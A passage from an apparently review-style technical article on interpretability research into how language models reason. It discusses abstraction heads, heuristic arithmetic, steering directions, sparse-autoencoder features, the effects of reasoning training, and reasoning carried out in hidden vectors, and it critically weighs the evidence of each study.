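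The outcome they measured, how closely the model's answers match people's, favours this conclusion. People's answers, including their mistakes, vary with content, so a model has to be sensitive to content to match them. A model that lost this sensitivity and answered every question correctly would match people less closely. The effect on the model's preference for the right answer went in the same direction, but the evidence was much weaker (a t-value of about 2 for the difference between the two kinds of heads, compared with about 12 for the match with people). Gemma-4-12B also had little correct reasoning to lose, since its accuracy was not far above the 50% that guessing would give.

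The random-head control has another weakness. Studdiford and Lupyan drew their random heads from the whole model, but content-sensitive heads tend to lie in earlier layers than abstraction-sensitive ones, and removing an early head disturbs everything after it. Depth may therefore account for part of the difference. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by taking control heads from the same layers as the heads they were testing.

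The better models also fit the account less well. DeepSeek-R1 answered 90% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.2 answered 87%, and their answers resembled people's less. Studdiford and Lupyan did not examine the internals of these two models. They think the models are more likely to have learned abstractions suited to the task than to have representations that are more abstract in general, and they say their results do not rule out abstract models of the world.

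### A sum without a procedure for adding

Content has much less room to affect arithmetic, but models may still do arithmetic without a general procedure. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models add and subtract with a "bag of heuristics". They find MLP neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers, such as one number falling within a certain range, and raise the scores of answers that fit. In their analysis, many such neurons acting together, in no particular order, account for most of a model's accuracy on arithmetic prompts.

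At school, one adds 38 and 47 by adding 8 and 7, writing 5, carrying 1, and then adding 1, 3 and 4 to get 8, which gives 85. In a made-up example, a model has only three neurons relevant to this sum, and each adds one point to every answer it promotes.

| The neuron responds to | It favours | 75 | 83 | 85 | 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number in the thirties and one in the forties | 70 to 88 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
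| Last digits 8 and 7 | Answers ending in 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both numbers in the upper half of their tens | 80 to 88 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The model answers 85, although no neuron has computed the sum or carried a digit. The same approach can fail on a similar problem. For 34 + 47, the first neuron again favours 70 to 88, and another might favour answers ending in 1. But 34 is in the lower half of the thirties, so the third neuron doesn't activate, and 71 ties with 81. The model needs another heuristic to break the tie, whereas the school method works unchanged, even for 20-digit numbers.

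Such heuristics are compatible with the earlier finding that one circuit solves sums written in either digits or words, because the neurons could respond to a number's size and last digit in either format. Researchers who studied only attention heads would find the heads that bring 38 and 47 to the final position but miss the neurons that turn them into 85.

### What each account counts as reasoning

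Yang and colleagues hold that abstract reasoning requires variables that stay the same whatever fills them, and operations that refer to a variable's value without containing it. Models often fall short of this standard on the everyday questions. Studdiford and Lupyan reply that people fall short of it too, so anyone who denies on these grounds that models reason would also have to deny that people reason.

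Nikankin and colleagues distinguish general algorithms from memorisation and heuristics, and classify arithmetic as heuristic. The heuristic sum still counts as reasoning-like computation, even if the method doesn't work for every number, because "between 80 and 88" and "ends in 5" are intermediate results that the prompt does not state.

Most of the findings do not contradict one another because they concern different tasks. Random tokens and single letters remove nearly all content, so a model can succeed only by using structure, while a question about stew and a stove lets it draw on what it has learned about stew. The two studies also agree on some points. Yang and colleagues found traces of particular tokens in their abstract heads, and Studdiford and Lupyan found heads that respond to structure.

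However, models can learn different methods for the same task, depending on their training data. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns. To test for a variable, they subtracted the average representation of A at the last item of the example and added that of B. This switched the answer to that of the other pattern 98% of the time in models trained with tokens that could play either role, but almost never in models trained with each token in a fixed role. The fixed-role models still answered nearly all new prompts correctly when tokens kept their roles, apparently because they had learned which tokens go with which role. Those with a vocabulary of only 100 tokens failed when the test reversed the roles.

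The variables appeared more readily when training included a wider variety of tokens and patterns. Li and Webb found symbol abstraction heads in the first layer of their transformers but neither of the other two types. Instead, the later layers gradually rotated the representation of the two candidate tokens, depending on the pattern, until the right one lay in the directions from which the output is read. A network with no attention also passed the variable test every time. Different networks can therefore carry out the same abstract step in different ways, so failing to find a particular type of head does not show that a model lacks the step.

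A direct comparison would need both kinds of test in one model. Gemma-2 is a candidate, since it shows the three stages and is also among the models that answered the everyday questions. Researchers could remove its symbol abstraction heads while it answers those questions, and score how often it is right instead of how closely it matches people. This would show whether the heads that handle patterns like "iac ilege iac" also contribute to answering a question about a painting north of Ali.

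## Steering directions and the effects of training for reasoning

Li and Webb switched a small transformer's answer by subtracting one average vector and adding another. Researchers call this kind of edit steering when they apply it throughout a question or a whole answer to change how a model approaches a task. They have used steering to look for something like a switch for reasoning, and to compare models before and after training for reasoning, because a direction that already works in the earlier model cannot have come from the later training.

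### A direction from two averages

To compute a steering direction, researchers run the model on two sets of prompts, record the residual stream at one layer (often at the last token), and subtract one average from the other:

$$r=\frac{1}{|D_1|}\sum_{x\in D_1}h(x)-\frac{1}{|D_0|}\sum_{x\in D_0}h(x),\qquad h'=h+\alpha r$$

where $D_1$ contains the prompts with the property of interest, $D_0$ those without it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. Suppose the vectors for sums average (3, 1, 4) and those for factual questions average (1, 1, 2). The direction is then (2, 0, 2), and steering with $\alpha=0.5$ turns (2, 1, 5) into (3, 1, 6). A negative $\alpha$ pushes the other way. Ablation removes the hidden state's component along $r$, as amnesic probing does with a probe's direction.

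The direction $r$ includes every average difference between the two sets. If the sums contain digits and the factual questions do not, part of $r$ will represent digits.

### Reasoning against recall

In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) computed such a direction for reasoning as opposed to memory recall, in four families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They had GPT-4o score questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering 14 subjects, from 0 for pure recall to 1 for several steps of reasoning. Questions above 0.5 went into the reasoning set and the rest into the recall set. Their other reasoning tasks were GSM8K and its multilingual version, MGSM, and their other recall tasks were PopQA, a set of factual questions, and the humanities part of a Chinese exam collection.

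The direction separated the reasoning datasets from the recall datasets across languages and answer formats. In Llama-3-8B, a question's position along the direction had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's score. In three of the four model families, the base and instruction-tuned versions gave similar results layer by layer, so the direction probably formed during pretraining.

The direction's meaning depends on the scores, however, and GPT-4o assigned these under instructions to add 0.5 if a question contained numbers or percentages and 0.3 for each calculation. Human ratings agreed closely with GPT-4o's, but the raters were three of the study's authors, who followed the same instructions. Their agreement shows that GPT-4o applied the instructions as intended, but it doesn't show that the scores measure reasoning. A direction that represented only whether a question needs a calculation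 would also separate most of these datasets. Syllogisms without numbers would be a better test.

Hong and colleagues steered the models by adding the direction at every token of the question. They used a positive $\alpha$ for reasoning tasks and a negative one for recall tasks, and chose its size using separate validation questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after steering.

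| Base model | MMLU-Pro, recall | PopQA | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 41.1 → 48.3 | 33.4 → 35.6 | 24.2 → 33.5 | 49.0 → 53.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 37.5 → 50.1 | 29.2 → 30.3 | 29.2 → 44.7 | 61.9 → 63.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8 → 43.6 | 30.1 → 30.9 | 20.8 → 21.7 | 35.1 → 36.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 19.4 → 25.0 | 19.2 → 20.1 | 11.3 → 16.5 | 11.5 → 12.3 |

The largest gains are on MMLU-Pro, whose questions were also used to compute the direction. Gains on the other tests are mostly small. The table compares steered models only with unsteered ones. Steering with a random direction of the same length, tuned on the same validation questions, would show how much of the gain comes from the tuning.

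Hong and colleagues have better evidence from varying $\alpha$ on three tests. As $\alpha$ rose from zero, accuracy increased on both GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic, which restates GSM8K problems with different numbers. As $\alpha$ fell below zero, accuracy improved on the recall questions but fell on the maths problems, and it fell more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K. They infer from this larger drop that the models had memorised parts of GSM8K. General damage to the model could not improve recall while making maths worse, so the direction does influence how the model answers.

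The direction's influence could be as simple as controlling whether the model attempts a calculation at all, in which case the parts that calculate lie elsewhere. In one example, the unsteered model is asked how fast a sound wave travels if its frequency is four times higher. It does a needless calculation and answers a quarter of the speed. When steered towards recall, it correctly answers that the speed stays the same.

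### Features around words of hesitation

A difference of averages yields one direction for everything that distinguishes two sets of prompts. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large dictionary of directions and uses a few of them at a time to rebuild each hidden state:

$$f=\operatorname{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad h\approx W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $f$ is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises feature activity, so most features are zero for any given token.

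Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, trained an autoencoder with 65,536 features on layer 19 of a Llama model that had learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. To find features for reasoning, they compiled ten words that signal hesitation, reflection or a change of approach in R1's solutions. Their score for feature $i$ is

$$\text{ReasonScore}_i=m_i^{\text{near}}\,H_i^{0.7}-m_i^{\text{far}}$$

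where $m_i^{\text{near}}$ is the feature's share of all feature activity from two tokens before such a word to three tokens after it, $m_i^{\text{far}}$ is its share everywhere else, and $H_i$ measures how evenly its activity is spread over the ten words. A feature that responds to only one of the words has $H_i=0$, and one that responds equally to all of them has $H_i=1$. Suppose a feature supplies 0.2% of the activity near these words and 0.05% elsewhere. Its score is 0.0015 if it responds equally to all ten, and about half that if $H_i=0.5$.

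They examined the 200 highest-scoring features by hand and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They then steered the model with one feature at a time while it solved problems. The paper's summary reports a 2.2% gain on benchmarks with 20.5% longer reasoning, but the two figures come from different features. On MATH-500, steering with one feature raised accuracy from 93.2% to 95.4% and the average length only from 3,900 to 4,100 tokens. Steering with the other raised the average length to 4,700 tokens but accuracy only to 94.0%.

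The gain of 2.2 percentage points is 11 problems out of 500. Some of it may be luck, because Galichin and colleagues chose nine of the ten features they tested for doing best on MATH-500 in an earlier round. They did not use AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, to choose features. The best feature on AIME raised the score from 16 problems to 20, with slightly shorter solutions. That is a large improvement, but it is the best result from ten features on a small test.

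### Whether the features exist only in reasoning models

Galichin and colleagues also claim that these features are absent from models without reasoning training. To test this, they trained an autoencoder on the activations of the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, as it processed ordinary text. They then continued the training after switching to the reasoning model, switching the text to R1's written solutions, or switching both. They counted a feature as present if its cosine similarity with some direction in the new dictionary was at least 0.7.

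| Model and text | Share of the 46 features present |
|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary text | 0% |
| Reasoning model, ordinary text | 0% |
| Base model, written reasoning | 4% |
| Reasoning model, written reasoning | 51–60% |

The last row comes closest to the conditions under which the features were first found, so it should have the most matches for features of any kind. Counting matches for features unrelated to reasoning would show how much of the jump is due to this similarity. The paper acknowledges that the comparison can also miss a feature whose direction rotated during training. Even at face value, the second row shows that the reasoning model doesn't use these directions enough on ordinary text for an autoencoder to learn them.

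A selection method based on words like "wait" might find features that detect only those words. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), Ma, Liang and colleagues tested for this in 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning text. In each, they took the 100 features whose activity differed most between written reasoning and ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each feature into 64-token passages of web text. The insertions activated between 45% and 90% of the features to a statistically significant degree.

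In a harder test of the remaining features, Gemini 3 Pro proposed what each one might be detecting, then wrote passages that contained no reasoning but should activate it, and paraphrases of reasoning that should not. It had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples. None of the 248 features tested met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

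Ma and colleagues explain why sparse autoencoders might favour such cues. Suppose written reasoning always activates one direction for "wait" with strength 1, while everything else that reasoning texts share is spread over 100 directions with a typical strength of 0.1 each. In their simplified model, the sparsity penalty reduces every strength by a fixed amount and sets anything smaller than that amount to zero. If the amount is 0.2, the cue keeps a strength of 0.8 and nearly all the other directions are set to zero, even though the two parts were equally large when measured by the sum of their squared strengths.

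The tests included Galichin and colleagues' own autoencoder, where inserted tokens activated 77 of the 100 features for one set of reasoning text and 59 for the other. But Ma and colleagues chose features by a different score, so they did not test the 46 features directly. Their standard is also very strict, and it is unclear whether a single feature for any abstract property could survive ten rounds of deliberate attack. Sensitivity to "wait" does not prove that a feature is shallow, because a model that reads "wait" may start to represent a change of mind. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to individual features and allow that reasoning may be spread over many.

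Their results do weaken the inference that a feature carries out the reasoning because it is active when the model hesitates. A feature that makes a model write "wait" more often could raise accuracy by prompting the model to check its work, while other parts of the network do the checking. In their own small steering trial, three features produced no gains, and one cut accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, from 37.9% to 13.6%.

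### A base model steered by its trained successor

If some parts of a model do the checking and others determine when to check, training could improve either. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to tell these apart by building a hybrid of a base model and the "thinking" model that developers had trained from it. They first used a very small autoencoder, with 5 to 15 features, to sort the sentences of the thinking model's solutions into categories. For each category, they trained a steering vector in the base model. The hybrid then works as follows:

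1. Both models predict the next token of the same text. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token.
2. If they disagree, the autoencoder assigns the thinking model's hidden state to a category.
3. The hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model's hidden state, about 37% of the way through its layers, and the base model chooses the token. A small extra network sets the strength.

The researchers measured the share of the accuracy gap between the two original models that the hybrid closed. Three of the thinking models came from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, so they can be compared directly.

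| Thinking model | Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Further competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 94% | 60% | 49% |
| R1-Distill | Imitation of DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 32% | 15% | 13% |
| QwQ | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 29% | 14% | 16% |

Across four model sizes, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning. For models trained by imitation, the abstract reports 11%, though the individual results average closer to 8%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while imitation adds new ones.

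Steering affected only about 5–12% of tokens in the reinforcement-learning pairs. Controls on two pairs showed that the choice of categories, vectors and positions mattered. The full method closed about 77% of the gap in these pairs, compared with 20–28% when the categories were chosen at random. With random vectors in place of the trained ones, the hybrid did worse than the base model. Steering at random positions closed 28% of the gap for the large model and made the small one worse.

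But the thinking model contributes more than timing. It processes every token of the solution as it is written, and differences between its predictions and the base model's show where the base model might be about to go wrong. The category vectors also contain information from the thinking model, because Venhoff and colleagues trained them to make the base model produce the thinking model's next token. A handful of vectors cannot store the answers to hundreds of problems, so the base model must do much of the problem solving. The vectors could still encode useful tendencies that the base model lacked.

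Part of the gap may also have little to do with reasoning. On GSM8K, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored 69.5%, slightly below the 7-billion-parameter model's 71.5%. The larger model is unlikely to be worse at primary-school mathematics, so some of its errors probably came from how it handled the prompt, which steering could correct easily. On the two harder tests, where such errors matter less, the hybrids of these two sizes closed only 49–60% of the gap. The rest of the gap could be new ability or just something that a few vectors cannot express.

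### Old directions with new effects

Training by imitation can still build on representations already in the base model, despite the low figures. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of thought and tries another. They found a direction in the hidden states of the base Llama-3.1-8B. Steering with it reliably made the version trained on R1's solutions backtrack, but not the base model. The tokens associated with the direction did not offer a simple explanation for this effect.

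The direction therefore existed before the training but affected behaviour only afterwards. Ward and colleagues infer that training formed new circuits that use an existing representation. This also helps explain why Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid closed essentially none of the gap for this pair of models. If the base model's later layers do not turn the direction into backtracking, steering the base model along it will achieve little.

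Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Primitives and Compositional Geometry of Reasoning in Language Models*, compared Phi-4 with Phi-4-Reasoning, mainly on the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of places. They sorted the hidden states at layer 17 into 50 clusters and matched each cluster to what the model was writing at the time, such as calculating a distance, going to the nearest unvisited place or checking a result. They call these steps algorithmic primitives. General steps, such as verification, recalling the instructions and planning the final answer, made up a larger share of Phi-4-Reasoning's solutions than of Phi-4's.

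For each cluster, they then averaged the outputs of 35 attention heads and added the resulting vector to Phi-4's residual stream. The vector for going to the nearest place raised the share of such routes by 56%, and a vector for verification raised the number of checks to about eight times its normal level. Two vectors taken from mathematics problems also made Phi-4 propose more routes, as Phi-4-Reasoning does. Phi-4 can evidently produce these behaviours without the extra training that Phi-4-Reasoning received.

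The vectors also affect behaviours other than the ones they are named for. The one for calculating distances nearly tripled the number of checks. The figures are the largest effects across six layers and several strengths, and they count behaviours, not correct solutions. A model that checks its work eight times as often may just be more likely to write sentences that sound like checking. Lippl and colleagues did find that combining vectors improved accuracy in one case. They added together a vector for finding the end of a path and one for comparing rewards. With this sum and no examples in the prompt, Llama-3-8B chose the path with the better end point as accurately as it normally does with examples. The effect was weaker in both Phi-4 models.

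Training also seems to change some behaviours much more than others. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares thinking models with instruction-tuned ones. The gap between them persisted from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters in the three behaviours that thinking training amplifies most. Other behaviours changed little, and at 32 billion parameters the instruction-tuned models matched or exceeded the thinking models on them.

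In *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, Shao and Wu (2025) attribute reasoning mainly to the output projection, the matrix in each attention block that turns the heads' results into the vector added to the residual stream. In their view, the other matrices contribute more to fluent dialogue. This claim would partly fit Ward and colleagues' account, since changing this matrix could send existing information in new directions. But Li and colleagues' training with frozen layers suggests that a matrix need not be where the model reasons, even if training changes it a lot or changing it alone is enough to improve reasoning.

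None of these comparisons found a separate reasoning part that only the trained model has, and Nepal and colleagues found the same critical layers before and after such training. The evidence that training improves timing is strongest for reinforcement learning on mathematics, where steering a base model recovers at least half the gap with the trained model. Training by imitation seems to do more than change timing. It appears to connect existing representations to new behaviour, since the base model does not respond to those representations in the same way.

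### Widely and narrowly used weights

All these methods act on a model's activity. Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, instead look for a division in the weights. They examine how sharply the training loss rises when a weight changes slightly, which is its curvature. For a small change $\delta$ along a direction $v$ in the space of weights, near a point where training has settled,

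$$\ell(\theta+\delta v)\approx\ell(\theta)+\tfrac12\,\delta^2\,v^\top H v$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and $v^\top Hv$ is the curvature along $v$.

Suppose one direction matters a little to each of 1,000 texts, with a curvature of 1 in every case, so its average is also 1. Another matters only to a single text that the model has memorised. Its curvature is 100 for that text and zero for the others, so its average is 0.1. Ranking directions by average curvature therefore puts widely shared machinery at the top and storage for individual texts near the bottom. Merullo and colleagues approximate the curvature of each weight matrix, split the matrix into components, and delete those with low curvature. (LASER, by contrast, ranks directions by how strongly the matrix acts along them.)

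The edit sharply reduced the model's verbatim recitation of training text, including text the edit did not target. It worked better than an existing method for making models forget, and did less damage to the prediction of ordinary text. The model could still reason logically and answer factual questions from a passage in the prompt, but it got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts without a passage.

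This result thus groups arithmetic with memory, whereas Hong and colleagues' direction groups it with reasoning. The result makes sense if models add with many narrow heuristics, as Nikankin and colleagues argue, because each heuristic would work only for certain numbers. Merullo and colleagues similarly suggest that arithmetic relies on specialised directions in the weights even when the model has not memorised the particular sum.

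The edit separates weights that many inputs use from weights that few inputs use. It does not separate reasoning from text continuation, since logic and ordinary prediction both largely survive it. Logic may survive because it uses the same weights as the rest of language processing, or because it has its own weights that many logic problems use.

### Vectors in place of written steps

In a written chain of thought, every intermediate step passes through the choice of a token. Some researchers have trained models to skip that choice. In Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model's final hidden state at one step becomes its input at the next:

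$$e_{t+1}=h_L(t)$$

where $e_{t+1}$ is the next input vector and $h_L(t)$ the last layer's output. The model chooses no tokens until it is ready to answer. Its training gradually replaces written steps with vectors, so the steps themselves no longer have to predict any words.

Researchers can still read off which answer such a model favours after each step. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) does this for multiple-choice questions. It counts a model as backtracking if one answer leads for at least three steps in a row, and a different answer later does the same and becomes the final answer. This happened on 32% of questions. In 72% of these cases, the abandoned answer was the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question, compared with 25% expected by chance. Only 52% of the changes ended at the right answer, but accuracy was 34% higher on questions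 where the model backtracked than on those where it did not. The paper attributes the higher accuracy to backtracking, but the two groups contain different questions, so the difference does not establish the cause.

CODI, a method from 2025, trains one model to solve problems both as a teacher, which writes out the steps, and as a student, which answers after a fixed number of vectors (six in the version described here). A further training term pulls the student's hidden states towards the teacher's at the point where the answer begins.

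CODI's developers tried to show the benefit of the vectors by comparing CODI with a separate model trained only to give direct answers. Researchers who later studied CODI object that this baseline never saw the written steps in the training data. CODI did, and it uses the same weights for written steps and for vectors, so it might have done better even if the vectors were useless. The researchers therefore trained a single version of Llama-3.2-1B to answer in all three ways, directly, after written steps, and after vectors. The table gives its accuracy in per cent.

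| Test | Direct answer | Written steps | Vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 36.7 | 42.1 | 41.6 |
| MultiArith | 67.8 | 80.4 | 83.3 |
| SVAMP | 45.8 | 48.5 | 48.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 67.2 | 64.8 | 66.9 |

Compared with the fairer baseline, the vectors still help on the three sets of arithmetic problems, about as much as written steps do, but they do not help with common-sense questions.

The same group looked for intermediate results in three-step problems. In one, a team of 3 recruits 5 members, and then everyone recruits 2 more people, so the intermediate results are 8 and 16 and the answer is 24. The logit lens showed the first intermediate result at the third vector and the second at the fifth. Replacing either vector with an average from problems with the same intermediate value did not lower accuracy, but using an average from problems with other values did. Replacing the fifth vector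 also changed some answers to the number implied by the new value, far more often than substituting a random vector did.

The model never writes these steps out as words, yet its ordinary unembedding can decode them as number tokens. CODI's training may encourage this, because it also trains the same weights to write those numbers out. A model that learned to reason in vectors without training on written steps might store its results in a form that is harder to decode.

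The vectors also account for only part of the model's accuracy. When the researchers averaged away the specific numbers in the prompt's hidden states, the model almost never answered correctly. Restoring the original vectors raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% for the intact model. Vectors from other problems with the same intermediate values worked equally well, so the vectors mainly contribute those values. The model seems to calculate the rest from the question itself, in the same layers it uses to read the question.
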